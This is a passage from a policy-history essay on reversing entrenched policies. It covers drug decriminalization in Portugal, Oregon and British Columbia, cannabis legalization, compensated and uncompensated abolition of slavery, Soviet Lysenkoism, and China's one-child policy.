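Drug enforcement falls most heavily on people with little influence over it. The ACLU calculated that in 2018 police arrested Black Americans for marijuana possession at 3.6 times the rate of white Americans, although the two groups used marijuana at about the same rate. *Community supervision during Oregon's partial decriminalization Measure 110* cites an estimate that 58 percent of state prisoners meet the criteria for drug dependence. Many states bar prisoners from voting, and some extend the ban beyond their release. James Forman Jr. showed in *Locking Up Our Own* (2017) that many Black officials and voters in Washington, DC, nonetheless supported tough drug laws because drug markets were ruining their neighborhoods.

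The law on crack cocaine shows how hard it is to correct even a recognized error. In 1986 Congress set the same five-year minimum sentence for selling 5 grams of crack as for selling 500 grams of powder cocaine. Most people convicted of selling crack were Black. In 1995 Congress's own expert body, the US Sentencing Commission, proposed treating the two drugs equally. Congress voted the proposal down, and President Bill Clinton signed the rejection a year before he stood for reelection. Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010. In 2021 the House voted 361 to 66 to remove the difference entirely, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

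Legislators have reason to be cautious about relaxing drug laws, because voters can blame them if deaths then rise, while nobody in particular takes the blame for deaths under a law that has existed for decades. Public attention to drugs also usually rises when drugs are killing more people, which is when leniency looks most dangerous. Pew Research Center found that 37 percent of Americans named drugs as the top national problem in 1990, after the spread of crack, and only about 6 percent did in a later survey. By contrast, prosecutions that drew attention to blasphemy laws helped end them.

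### Portugal

Portugal decriminalized the possession of all drugs in July 2001. Buying and selling remained crimes, but someone caught with up to ten days' supply had to appear before a local panel, which usually included a social worker or psychologist. The panel could recommend treatment, impose a fine or do nothing. The government expanded treatment at the same time.

In Portugal, new HIV diagnoses among people who inject drugs fell from about 1,000 in 2001 to 18 in 2017, and the rate of drug deaths stayed far below the European average. Wider access to methadone and clean needles probably explains much of this, so these figures do not isolate the effect of decriminalization. But they show that a country can stop treating users as criminals without a large rise in deaths. *The Washington Post* reported in 2023 that overdoses in Lisbon and public drug use had increased, after budget cuts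 weakened the treatment system. Some mayors and police wanted tougher rules, but the law has remained in force through several changes of government.

### Measure 110

Oregon tried something similar with less preparation. In November 2020, 58 percent of voters approved Measure 110, which replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug with a $100 fine. People could avoid the fine by calling a hotline for a health screening, and cannabis taxes would pay for treatment. The law took effect in February 2021, but the state did not distribute most of the first $287 million for services until 2022. Salon (2023) reports that the hotline received 119 calls in its first 15 months, at a cost of $7,000 each. While Portuguese police could send a user to a panel within days, police in Oregon could only write a ticket, which most people ignored.

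Overdose deaths in Oregon rose by 41 percent within a year, compared with 13 percent nationally, according to Scientific American. By August 2023, 64 percent of Oregonians in a poll cited by Time wanted to undo at least part of the measure decriminalizing drug possession. The legislature voted in March 2024 to make possession a misdemeanor again, punishable by up to six months in jail, and the change took effect that September.

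Researchers still disagree about whether Measure 110 caused any of the deaths. Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths*, estimated what would have happened without the measure by using a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other states that matched Oregon's earlier death rate. He found 181 additional deaths in 2021, an increase of 23 percent. But fentanyl, a very potent synthetic opioid, was spreading from east to west across the country. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, found that it took over Oregon's market in the first half of 2021, just as the measure took effect. When they adjusted for its spread, measured by the share of drugs seized by police that contained fentanyl, the effect of decriminalization disappeared, with a plausible range from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more over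 two years.

Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, object that decriminalization itself may have changed the share of police laboratory samples that contain fentanyl. Suppose the laboratories test 100 samples with fentanyl and 900 without, so the share is 10 percent. If police stop arresting users and send in only half as many samples without fentanyl, the share rises to 18 percent although there is no more fentanyl than before. Adjusting for the share would then hide part of the law's effect. Using synthetic controls of their own, Hall and colleagues estimate about 1,186 additional deaths in Oregon between 2021 and 2023. They report that deaths still appear to rise when they adjust for other measures of fentanyl.

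Hall and colleagues also attribute 1,895 deaths to a change in Washington State, where a court struck down the drug possession law in February 2021 and legislators made possession a misdemeanor that July. That is nearly as many deaths per person as in Oregon, even though possession was legal in Washington for only five months. They can point out that drug arrests fell sharply in both states. But fentanyl also reached both at about the same time, so something their measures miss could have raised deaths in both.

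Portland State University's *PSU Researchers Release Final Report in Landmark Project* describes a three-year study that found little evidence that the measure increased deaths or crime. The researchers say drug deaths were rising quickly before it began and peaked in 2023, before Oregon restored criminal penalties. The question remains open, but the legislature acted before most of this research existed. The rise in deaths after the law changed and the sight of people using drugs on the streets of Portland were enough to persuade legislators.

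### British Columbia

In January 2023, the Canadian government began a three-year exemption that let adults in British Columbia carry up to 2.5 grams of opioids, cocaine, methamphetamine or ecstasy. After complaints about drug use in parks and hospitals, the province asked the federal government to make possession in most public places a crime again, and it agreed in May 2024. The province did not seek to renew the exemption, which expired on January 31, 2026. Hai Nguyen and colleagues found in 2025 that hospital admissions for opioid poisoning had risen after decriminalization, but they found no clear change in deaths.

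This pilot ended without needing a vote by any legislature. Time limits make mistakes easier to undo, but here only the reform had one, so prohibition returned by default.

### Cannabis

Legalization has lasted much better for cannabis. California allowed its medical use in 1996, Colorado and Washington voted in 2012 to allow it for any adult, and 24 states allowed adult use by the end of 2023. In Gallup's polls, support for legalization rose from 12 percent in 1969 to 68 percent in 2024.

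In November 2026 Massachusetts held the first statewide vote on repealing cannabis legalization, which about 54 percent of its voters had approved in 2016. *Massachusetts Overwhelmingly Rejects Marijuana Legalization Repeal Measure* (2026), from the pro-legalization group NORML, reports that 75.6 percent voted to keep legal sales and home growing. Policy feedback now helps the reformers, because legal cannabis has its own shops, workers and customers. On the same day, Idaho voters rejected an amendment that would have stopped citizens from proposing legalization by ballot initiative.

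Federal law has changed more slowly. Cannabis has been in Schedule I, the strictest category, since 1970. The DEA proposed moving it to Schedule III in May 2024 and received more than 42,000 comments, according to Ohio State University Moritz College of Law's *Federal Marijuana Reform Timeline* (2026). The process then stalled. On April 23, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) immediately moved two kinds of cannabis to Schedule III: medicines approved by federal regulators and products sold under state medical licenses. It bypassed the government's own procedures by using the attorney general's power to carry out the Single Convention, a treaty that usually protects prohibition.

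Opponents sued, but in September a federal appeals court refused to suspend the order. At the end of October the DEA began approving more than 900 medical dispensaries. Angell (2026) reports in *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules* that on November 25 a court blocked new restrictions the agency wanted to impose on such companies. The proposal to move all other cannabis to Schedule III went to a hearing in June and was still undecided in November. Recreational sales therefore remain a federal crime, even in states that license and tax them. Moving cannabis to Schedule III, which covers prescription drugs, would not change that.

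### Drugs and alcohol compared

Alcohol prohibition lasted 14 years, while the war on drugs is in its fifty-sixth year. The drug war lacks most of the conditions that helped repeal succeed in 1933.

| | Alcohol | Illegal drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Time under national ban | 1920–1933 | Since 1970, much longer for some drugs |
| US adults who have tried it (2026) | 84% | Marijuana 54%, cocaine 16%, heroin 4% |
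| Earlier tax revenue | About a third of federal revenue before the First World War | Very little |
| Organized opposition | Mass membership, united on repeal | Smaller groups, divided over which drugs to legalize |
| Model of regulation | Licensed bars and state-run stores | Similar rules for cannabis, none widely accepted for heroin |

The figures on use come from YouGov's *Drugs and Alcohol* (2026), which also found that 94 percent of adults would never consider trying heroin. In 1932, by contrast, most voters could expect the repeal of Prohibition to benefit them or someone they knew. They also remembered legal saloons and could compare the ban with what came before it, whereas hardly anyone alive today remembers legal heroin.

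Revenue gives legislators less reason to repeal drug prohibition now than it gave them to repeal alcohol prohibition in 1933. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Katherine Waldock estimated in 2010 that taxing all illegal drugs would raise about $47 billion a year, roughly 2 percent of federal revenue at the time. On Boudreaux and Pritchard's account of 1933, a sum that size would create little pressure for repeal. Revenue matters more to the states, which already collect billions of dollars a year from cannabis.

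Cannabis resembles alcohol on most of these points, since more than half of adults have tried it and states could regulate it much as they regulate alcohol. It is also the only major illegal drug that Americans have legalized on a large scale. This comparison explains why the drug war has survived better than policy feedback does, because police departments and the DEA also profited from the ban on cannabis but could not keep the ban in place in 24 states.

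The best-tested alternative to prohibiting heroin is providing it as medical treatment. Since 1994, Swiss clinics have given pharmaceutical heroin, under supervision, to people for whom other treatment has failed. Trials found that patients committed fewer crimes and used less street heroin. In 2008, 68 percent of Swiss voters voted to make the program permanent, and on the same day 63 percent voted against legalizing cannabis.

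## Abolishing slavery by payment and by war

Slaveholders had much more to lose from reform than the police departments and drug agencies that profit from prohibition. The law treated the people they held as property that they could sell, mortgage or leave to their children. Abolition would wipe out a large part of their wealth, and many of them sat in the legislatures that would have to vote for it.

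In the United States this obstacle grew over time. The economic historian Roger Ransom estimates that all American slaves were worth about $300 million in 1805 and nearly $3 billion in 1860. Their number rose from about one million to four million, so the average price rose from roughly $300 to $750. Britain bought out its slaveholders, but the American government made similar offers to only a few of its own, and only after a war over slavery had begun.

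### The campaign in Britain

British campaigners, many of them Quakers, organized against the slave trade in the 1780s. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, but slavery itself continued. In 1823 the government asked the colonies to improve the treatment of slaves, but planters controlled most of the colonial assemblies and did little.

In December 1831 enslaved people in western Jamaica stopped work and began burning estates. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, had planned a strike for wages, and many rebels believed the king had already freed them. The rebels damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates before troops defeated them. The Gazette's *This month in history* reports that more than 200 enslaved people were killed in the revolt and over 300 executed, while Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* reports that about 900 were killed before the executions.

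According to the Economic History Society's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, Parliament abolished slavery partly to prevent another revolt. The timing fits, since Parliament appointed a committee to consider abolition a week after Sharpe's execution. But revolts in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823 had not led to abolition. One difference was that white Jamaicans burned chapels and attacked the Baptist and Methodist missionaries they blamed for the revolt, and some missionaries went home to tell British congregations about it. Haigh (2020) quotes a missionary memoir that gives this persecution much of the credit for abolition, though its author was not neutral.

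Parliament had also changed. Before 1832, West Indian interests could find seats in small boroughs with few voters. ECPPEC's *Slavery, Abolition & Black Voters* gives the example of Robert Sewell, a former attorney general of Jamaica who became the member for Grampound in 1796 and spoke against abolishing the slave trade. Grampound was so corrupt that Parliament later took away its seats. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished dozens of similar boroughs and gave seats to industrial towns, where many voters belonged to Protestant churches that opposed slavery. The Act's framers mainly wanted to strengthen aristocratic government by giving it popular consent, as Berman explains in *On the Reform Act of 1832*.

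In the election that followed, abolitionists published lists of acceptable candidates and pressed them for pledges. Only about 35 members of the new House of Commons represented the interests of the sugar colonies. The government still negotiated, because slaveholders had allies in the House of Lords and it wanted the colonial assemblies to cooperate.

### Twenty million pounds

The British government first offered slave owners a loan of £15 million, along with twelve years of compulsory labor from the people it freed. The owners demanded more money, and the government replaced the loan with a grant of £20 million. Tax Justice Network (2020) puts the grant at 40 percent of the Treasury's annual income, or about 5 percent of GDP. Citing the Treasury, it adds that taxpayers finished paying off the resulting debt only in 2015.

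Anson and Bennett (2022) report in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* that the government borrowed £15 million of the compensation through a group of financiers led by Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and paid the other £5 million in government stock. Most owners who received stock soon sold it for cash.

In *The Price of Emancipation*, Draper says the offer set off a "feeding frenzy" among the British elite. Shares in slave property had passed through wills, marriage settlements and annuities to thousands of people who had never seen a plantation. John Beckles Hyndman, a barrister who apparently never took a case, received over £40,000 for 791 enslaved people. A University College London submission to the REF, a national assessment of research, estimates that up to 10 percent of British elites benefited directly from slave-ownership. Because so many influential families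 had a stake, abolition without payment would have faced much stronger resistance.

The grant came to about £25 for each of the roughly 800,000 people freed, less than half their market value. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated in 1974 that the compulsory labor the freed people still had to perform was worth nearly as much to the owners as the grant. If so, almost half of the owners' compensation came from the labor of the people they had enslaved, who received no money or land themselves.

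### Apprenticeship

The *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (Irish Statute Book) declared slavery "utterly and for ever abolished" from August 1, 1834. But it turned enslaved people aged six or over into "apprenticed labourers", who had to keep working for the same owner. Field workers owed up to 45 hours a week until 1840, and others had to serve until 1838. Owners could sell the right to this labor. Apprentices could buy their way out at an appraised price, paid to owners whom the government was already compensating.

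Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in the Commons, had tried to shorten the apprenticeship further and lost by seven votes. Antigua and Bermuda skipped apprenticeship altogether. Elsewhere, magistrates sent apprentices to be flogged or put on treadmills, and reports of these punishments revived the campaign in Britain. In April 1838 Parliament passed an act to protect apprentices, as pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade* records. The colonial assemblies, which also feared unrest if only some apprentices went free that summer, then ended the system two years early. UNB Libraries' *An Act for terminating the Apprenticeship of the Praedial Labourers* summarizes the Barbados law, which also banned most evictions of workers until November 1.

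The owners kept the full £20 million. When workers left, some planters replaced them with indentured laborers from India, who signed contracts for several years and could go to jail for breaking them.

### Gradual emancipation in the northern states

Most northern American states with many slaves compensated owners with the unpaid labor of slaves' children instead of with tax money. New York's law of 1799 freed nobody who was already enslaved. Children born to enslaved women after that July would become free, but they had to work for their mother's owner until age 25 if female and 28 if male.

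Claudia Goldin's *The Economics of Emancipation* (1973) shows how owners could avoid even this loss. New York had 20,343 slaves in 1800 and 10,088 in 1820. Had the enslaved population grown at the usual rate, the 1820 count would have been about 19,000 higher. Owners had freed some of these missing people and abandoned others as children, but one historian believes that they illegally sold many to the South. Gradual abolition gave owners time and a reason to sell. In 1827, New York freed nearly everyone still enslaved there.

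### Lincoln's offers

The Constitution left slavery to the states, but Congress governed the District of Columbia directly. In April 1862, a year into the Civil War, Congress freed about 3,000 people there and set aside $1 million for their owners, an average of about $300 for each person freed. That was slightly less than half the price of a slave in 1860. Goldin thinks the owners accepted because they feared losing their slaves for nothing.

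Abraham Lincoln wanted the four slave states that had stayed in the Union to accept similar terms. He started with Delaware, which had only 1,798 slaves, and in late 1861 drafted a bill that would have paid the state $400 for each. Its supporters found that they lacked the votes and never introduced it. In March 1862 Lincoln calculated that buying every slave in the District and the four states at that price would cost about as much as 87 days of war.

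That July, most border-state congressmen rejected the idea. They doubted that Congress would find the money and objected to federal interference with slavery. Many white people in these states, including those who owned no slaves, also feared living alongside a large free Black population. One House bill included $20 million for sending freed people abroad, which was meant to ease this fear.

Maryland and Missouri abolished slavery during the war without paying slaveholders. Kentucky and Delaware kept slavery until the Thirteenth Amendment ended it in December 1865, and slaveholders there were not paid either. In February 1865, with the Confederacy close to defeat, Lincoln had proposed offering the slave states $400 million to stop fighting and ratify the amendment. His cabinet unanimously opposed the plan, and he dropped it.

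By then, the war had changed who had to agree to abolition. Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 declared slaves in rebel territory free, hundreds of thousands fled to Union lines, and about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army. The Thirteenth Amendment needed ratification by 27 of the 36 states. Eight of the first 27 to ratify were former Confederate states with new governments, several of which acted under pressure from Washington. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, then banned any payment to former owners for the loss of their slaves.

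### The cost of buying freedom and the cost of war

Goldin estimates that buying every American slave at 1860 prices would have cost $2.7 billion. Repaying this through 30-year bonds at 6 percent interest would have required about $195 million a year in taxes, or $7.25 for each white American. That was about 5 percent of the average income of $141.

*The Economic Cost of the American Civil War* (Goldin and Lewis, 1975) estimates that cost in two ways. The direct measure adds up military spending, destroyed property and the lost earnings of soldiers who died or were wounded. The indirect measure compares what Americans consumed up to 1909 with what they would have consumed if the economy had kept growing at roughly its prewar rate.

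| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of the war | $3.4 billion | $3.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Indirect cost of the war | $5.2 billion | $9.5 billion | $14.7 billion |
| Market value of all slaves | – | – | $2.7 billion |

By these estimates, the North alone could have bought every slave for less than it spent and lost in the war. The comparison understates the difference, because a purchase would have moved money from taxpayers to slaveholders, while the war destroyed lives and property.

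The indirect figure is weaker because it depends on a guess about how the economy would have grown. The least favorable assumptions that Goldin and Lewis tested reduce it to about $10 billion. It also includes up to $2 billion in output lost because freed people worked shorter hours, which they presumably regarded as a benefit. Neither figure includes the value of freedom itself. But these problems do not change the result, because the direct cost alone is well over twice the purchase price.

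### Whether the South would have sold

The United States would have had to spend a much larger share of its income than Britain did to end slavery through compensation, which some people think could have avoided the war. British compensation cost about 5 percent of a year's national income, while American compensation would have cost $2.7 billion, or around 60 percent. The yearly payments would have been about three times what the federal government spent in 1860.

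Nobody in 1860 knew what the war would cost, and many people on both sides expected a short war or none. Suppose a northern taxpayer had correctly predicted that a war would cost the North's existing population and their descendants about $5 billion. That taxpayer would still have needed to think war more than 50 percent likely before a guaranteed $2.7 billion payment for abolition looked like a bargain. Goldin points out that if southern leaders had known the same figures, they could have held out for a much larger sum.

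Slaveholders also had little wish to sell. Slave prices, adjusted for inflation, had risen by about 5 percent a year during the 1850s. The market price was what an owner would accept for one slave while slavery continued. White southerners might not have given up the whole system at that price, because slavery also supported their political power and their control over Black people.

Congress could not have forced the slave states to accept payment for emancipation without a constitutional amendment. In 1860 an amendment needed 25 of the 33 states, and only 18 were free, so at least seven slave states would have had to agree. Delaware refused payment even though slaves were less than 2 percent of its population and the war had already begun. South Carolina, where slaves were a majority, seems very unlikely to have accepted it in peacetime. Buying freedom was affordable in hindsight, but I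 see no point before the war at which enough slave states would have agreed to it.

### Brazil, France and Haiti

Brazil abolished slavery in 1888 without paying owners or fighting a civil war. Under an earlier, gradual law passed in 1871, children born to enslaved women were legally free, but their mothers' owners could keep them working until they were 21. During the 1880s abolitionists helped slaves escape, and in 1887 large numbers walked off the coffee plantations of São Paulo. Army officers asked not to be used to chase them. Many planters freed their remaining slaves, hoping they would stay as paid workers.

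By the time parliament voted, the number of slaves had fallen from about 1.5 million in 1872 to perhaps 700,000, and owners could no longer count on keeping them. The lower house passed the law by 83 votes to 9. Angry planters demanded compensation, and some turned against the monarchy. A military coup overthrew it the next year, but the new republic did not restore slavery.

France's revolutionary government abolished slavery in 1794, after a huge slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, its richest colony. Napoleon restored slavery in other colonies in 1802, with the support of planters who had received no compensation and wanted their workers back. The people of Saint-Domingue defeated his army and founded Haiti in 1804. France finally abolished slavery in its remaining colonies in 1848 and paid the owners. Payment may have helped the second abolition last, though by then Britain had also ended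 slavery in its nearby colonies.

Haiti's former slaves had to pay compensation two decades after winning their freedom. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs for the colonists' lost property, in return for recognizing Haiti's independence. Haiti borrowed from French banks to pay the first installment. France later reduced the total to 90 million francs, but Haitians were repaying related loans well into the twentieth century.

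### Paying slaveholders

Many abolitionists objected to compensation on principle because it treated the owners' claim as legitimate. They argued that if anyone deserved money, it was the people who had worked for nothing. The American Anti-Slavery Society took this position when it was founded in 1833. A British woodcut titled "John Bull Gulled Out Of Twenty Millions", reproduced in History Workshop's *The Legacies of British Slave-Ownership*, was a complaint on behalf of taxpayers. According to Hall, Draper and colleagues (2014) in *Legacies of British Slave-Ownership*, compensation also implied that the whole nation had sanctioned slavery, so former owners saw no reason to feel personally guilty and joined in celebrating Britain's moral superiority.

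Defenders of payment usually reply that refusing to pay would have kept people enslaved for longer. Frederick Douglass had escaped from slavery in Maryland, and in 1846 British friends bought his freedom for £150. Some abolitionists criticized him for accepting. He answered that the money was a ransom, and that paying a robber does not concede that the robber has a right to it.

I find this a convincing defense of paying owners when they can block abolition. In Britain they probably could have delayed it for years, and each year of delay would have kept about 800,000 people in slavery. But it does not explain why Parliament gave the freed people nothing. Parliament could have paid both groups, or paid owners less and spent the difference on land and schools for the freed people.

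### Was abolition bound to happen?

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once it no longer suited the economy. West Indian sugar was losing sales to cheaper competitors, and manufacturers wanted free trade. On this view, moral campaigners mattered less than they thought, and slavery would have ended without them.

Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave trade was still valuable when Parliament banned it. American slavery does not seem to have been dying out either, since buyers in 1860 were paying more than ever for enslaved people. Slavery was terribly wasteful if one counts the harm to the enslaved, but owners did not bear that harm. Economic change may have mattered more because it weakened the planters politically. By 1833 the manufacturing towns had gained seats in Parliament, and the sugar colonies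 had lost much of their influence there.

In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the British campaign depended on unusual circumstances. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it. The American Revolution made them worry about the morality of their empire, and opposing the slave trade became a way to prove their virtue. Brown thinks a mass movement might not have formed when it did, or at all, without that crisis.

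In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that slavery could plausibly have survived to the present day. He notes that slavery was common for most of recorded history, and that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used forced labor on a huge scale long after industrialization. The later spread of abolition is weak evidence that abolition was inevitable, because Britain used its navy, treaties and money to press other countries to end the slave trade.

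However, abolition had several partly separate beginnings. Vermont banned adult slavery in its 1777 constitution and Pennsylvania passed a gradual law in 1780, both before the mass campaign in Britain. The Haitians freed themselves. These cases suggest that some places would have abolished slavery even if the British campaign had failed. It is much less clear that the large plantation societies would have done so. If the American South had won its independence, slavery there might have lasted well into the twentieth century.

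### After Reconstruction

Southern legislatures almost immediately used the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for forced labor as a criminal punishment. In 1865 and 1866 they passed "Black Codes", which let officials arrest Black people for having no job and hire them out to employers. Congress overrode many of these laws during Reconstruction, the period when federal troops and new state governments protected Black people's right to vote.

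The protection did not last. President Andrew Johnson had already returned most of the land the army had given to freed families to its former owners. As a result, many families had to farm a landowner's fields for a share of the crop. They often fell into debt, and some states made it a crime to leave while owing money. After federal troops stopped intervening in southern politics in 1877, states leased growing numbers of prisoners, most of them Black, to mines, railroads and plantations. Alabama leased prisoners until 1928.

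White-controlled legislatures also took away the votes that could have changed these laws. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904, after a new constitution imposed literacy and property tests. The reversal brought back forced labor for many of the people whom abolition had freed, but it did not fully reinstate slavery. Employers could no longer sell people or separate their families at auction, and millions of Black southerners later moved north.

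The exception for criminal punishment is still in the federal Constitution. Several states have removed similar wording from their own constitutions since 2018. In November 2024, Nevada's voters voted to remove theirs, while California's rejected a measure to ban forced labor in prisons.

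## Reversal in closed political systems: Lysenkoism and the one-child policy

British abolitionists could publish lists of candidates and ask voters to choose between them. Soviet biologists and Chinese demographers who thought their governments had made a terrible mistake had to persuade a few party leaders, who also controlled the newspapers and the critics' jobs. Even so, the Soviet ban on genetics ended after 16 years and China's one-child limit after 35.

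### Lysenko's promises

Soviet genetics was among the best in the world in the 1920s. Its leading figure, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about 50 countries and built a national network of breeding stations. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, promoted *vernalization*, which means chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers can sow them in spring. Botanists already knew that chilling changes when a plant matures, but Lysenko claimed that it would also greatly increase harvests and that plants would pass the change on to their offspring. He and his allies later denied that genes exist.

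Experts advised careful tests of vernalization, but in 1931 the government ordered farms to adopt it immediately (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*). Stalin had forced peasants onto collective farms, people were going hungry, and officials wanted quick results. Lysenko promised new crop varieties in two or three years, while geneticists promised them in four or five. By 1935 it was clear that vernalization took too much labor and could stop seeds from germinating. Lysenko blamed enemies, which appealed to Stalin.

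During the purges of 1936–1938, the state shot 12 of the 52 full members of the Soviet agricultural academy, and Lysenko became its president. In 1939 he and an ally denounced Vavilov to the prime minister. Police arrested Vavilov the next year, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943.

### The session of August 1948

Universities still taught genetics after the war, and biologists sent the party many complaints about Lysenko, but Stalin protected him. Lysenko had promised Stalin a branching wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual harvest. Stalin also shared Lysenko's belief that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired during life. He personally reviewed the speech with which Lysenko opened a session of the agricultural academy on July 31, 1948.

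Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing statement, Lysenko revealed that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, which made further criticism an act of disloyalty. Three of the eight recanted immediately, and all the others did so later except Joseph Rapoport, whom the party expelled.

Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors. The head of a later Soviet commission on the history of genetics estimated that several thousand people lost their jobs or were demoted. At least three biologists killed themselves. Nobody has an exact count of the geneticists who died in the earlier purges. The damage Lysenko's methods did to harvests is even harder to estimate, because collectivization and grain seizures were also hurting farms. Those policies, more than his methods, caused the famine of 1932–1933, which killed about six million people.

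Many scientists who stayed in their posts professed support for Lysenko that they did not feel, a behavior known as preference falsification. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist who was president of the Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko and wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful." The plant breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetics to produce a high-yielding wheat, but told the 1948 session that he had followed Lysenko's school. Such pretenses allowed good science to continue, but they also gave Soviet leaders false evidence that the official doctrine worked.

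### Why Stalin's death was not enough

After Stalin died in March 1953, Nikita Khrushchev emerged as the new leader. Like Stalin, he needed bigger harvests, and so had reason to believe Lysenko, who again promised them.

Criticism did become less dangerous. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party leadership to end Lysenko's control of biology. Three biologists wrote it, but the signers included the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm and leaders of the nuclear and space programs. The party could not easily punish people who were building its bombs and rockets. Because of military needs, officials had already dropped a plan to condemn relativity and quantum theory at a session like the one in 1948.

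Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956, but he remained Khrushchev's adviser and got the post back for about a year in 1961. Meanwhile, physics institutes set up genetics laboratories, where biologists could work beyond his control.

In June 1964 the Academy of Sciences considered Nikolai Nuzhdin, a close ally of Lysenko, for full membership. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told the members that Lysenko's group was to blame for the backwardness of Soviet biology and the persecution of real scientists. They rejected Nuzhdin by a large majority. Members held their seats for life and voted by secret ballot, so they could oppose Khrushchev's favorite at little personal risk. Khrushchev was furious and threatened to break up the Academy.

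Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, mostly for reasons unrelated to Lysenko. Soviet newspapers soon began criticizing Lysenko, who lost his institute in 1965, and genetics returned to schools and universities. Events elsewhere in the Soviet bloc suggest that Khrushchev's support was the main reason the Soviet Union took so long to abandon Lysenkoism. Hungarian scientists had begun getting rid of it in 1953, and the Polish press dropped it after 1956.

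The reversal was never complete. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. Until the mid-1980s, people who investigated the session risked prosecution or exile. In 2014 a Russian Ministry of Culture program helped pay for a book that praised Lysenko as a great scientist.

### A missile scientist's population policy

In the 1970s the Chinese government pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have no more than two or three children. The *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at a given year's birth rates, fell from 5.7 in 1970 to 2.7 in 1978, according to *Growing old in China in socioeconomic and epidemiological context*. China's leaders wanted it lower still because they hoped to keep the population to 1.2 billion in 2000.

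In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the stricter policy to Song Jian, a leading missile scientist. She describes how he adapted population models from the Club of Rome, an international group that warned of limits to growth, and persuaded the leadership that nearly every couple should have only one child. Few people were qualified to challenge him, because Chinese universities had stopped teaching demography by the early 1950s. Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a provincial party school, argued that rural families would find the limit unthinkable. Marketplace (2010) reports that Liang lost the argument, even though Song had no reliable population data.

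The party announced the policy in an open letter to its members in September 1980. The demographer Tian Xueyuan recalls that it was supposed to last one generation, 25 years or at most 30. But no law set an end date, so the policy continued until someone decided to end it.

### Enforcement

*The End of China's One-Child Policy* (Wang, Gu and Cai, 2016) reports that in 1983 doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilizations, many of them involuntary. There were about 21 million births that year. Parents who had an extra child could lose 10 to 20 percent of their wages for years, and some local governments kept the child out of public schools.

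Rural resistance soon forced the government to make exceptions. By the end of 1989, 18 provinces let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. Ethnic minorities and some other groups also had looser limits, so "one-child policy" is a misleading name for the rules many families lived under.

The one-child policy created its own supporters, as the drug war did. According to Xin En Lee, who wrote for a Beijing business school, the family planning bureaucracy had half a million employees and 85 million part-time helpers. Local governments collected the fines, and superiors judged local officials above all on whether they met their birth targets.

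### The Yicheng pilot

Liang kept writing to party leaders, and in 1985 he got permission to test a two-child limit in Yicheng, a mostly rural county in Shanxi province. Couples there could have a second child if they married three years later than the legal minimum and the wife waited until she was about 30. Other counties ran similar pilots, but most ended by the early 1990s.

Yicheng's population grew by 22.8 percent between 1982 and 2010, compared with 29.8 percent nationally, according to China Daily (2013). This slower growth does not prove that the one-child limit was unnecessary, because Yicheng's birth rate was unusually low from the start. In 1984 it had about 11 births per 1,000 people, while other counties in the province averaged over 14.

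Qin and Wang (2017), in *Too early or too late*, addressed this problem by comparing Yicheng with a synthetic control, the method Spencer used to study drug deaths in Oregon. They built the control from counties in Shanxi that had similar birth rates before 1985. The two-child rule made no clear difference before 1990, while officials enforced neither policy strictly. In 2000 and 2010, Yicheng had about two more births per 1,000 people than the synthetic control. Qin and Wang call this effect small, and their estimate is probably too high because the comparison counties were more urban. But the difference is not trivial, since China as a whole had only about 12 births per 1,000 people in 2010. The result contradicts a well-known forecast that a national two-child policy would add about 18 births per 1,000 people.

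The pilot had little influence on the government for decades. Liang's explanation, quoted in Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades*, was that "if you're not a policymaker, it's hard to make a difference."

### From the first appeal to the end of the limits

In 2001 scholars from China's leading population institutes formed a group to study the one-child policy, and in 2004, 2009 and 2015 they appealed to the government to relax it. The 2000 census had put the fertility rate at 1.22, far below the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable. Family planning officials replied that parents were hiding births, and used a figure of about 1.8. Some parents were hiding births to avoid fines, so the policy had made the statistics needed to judge it less reliable. The 2010 census gave a rate of 1.18, which was harder to dismiss because it was the second result that low.

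Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012. Two months later, official statistics showed that the working-age population had begun to shrink. In March 2013 the government merged the family planning commission into the health ministry, so the one-child policy's strongest defenders no longer had their own ministry. That November the new leadership allowed couples to have two children if either parent was an only child.

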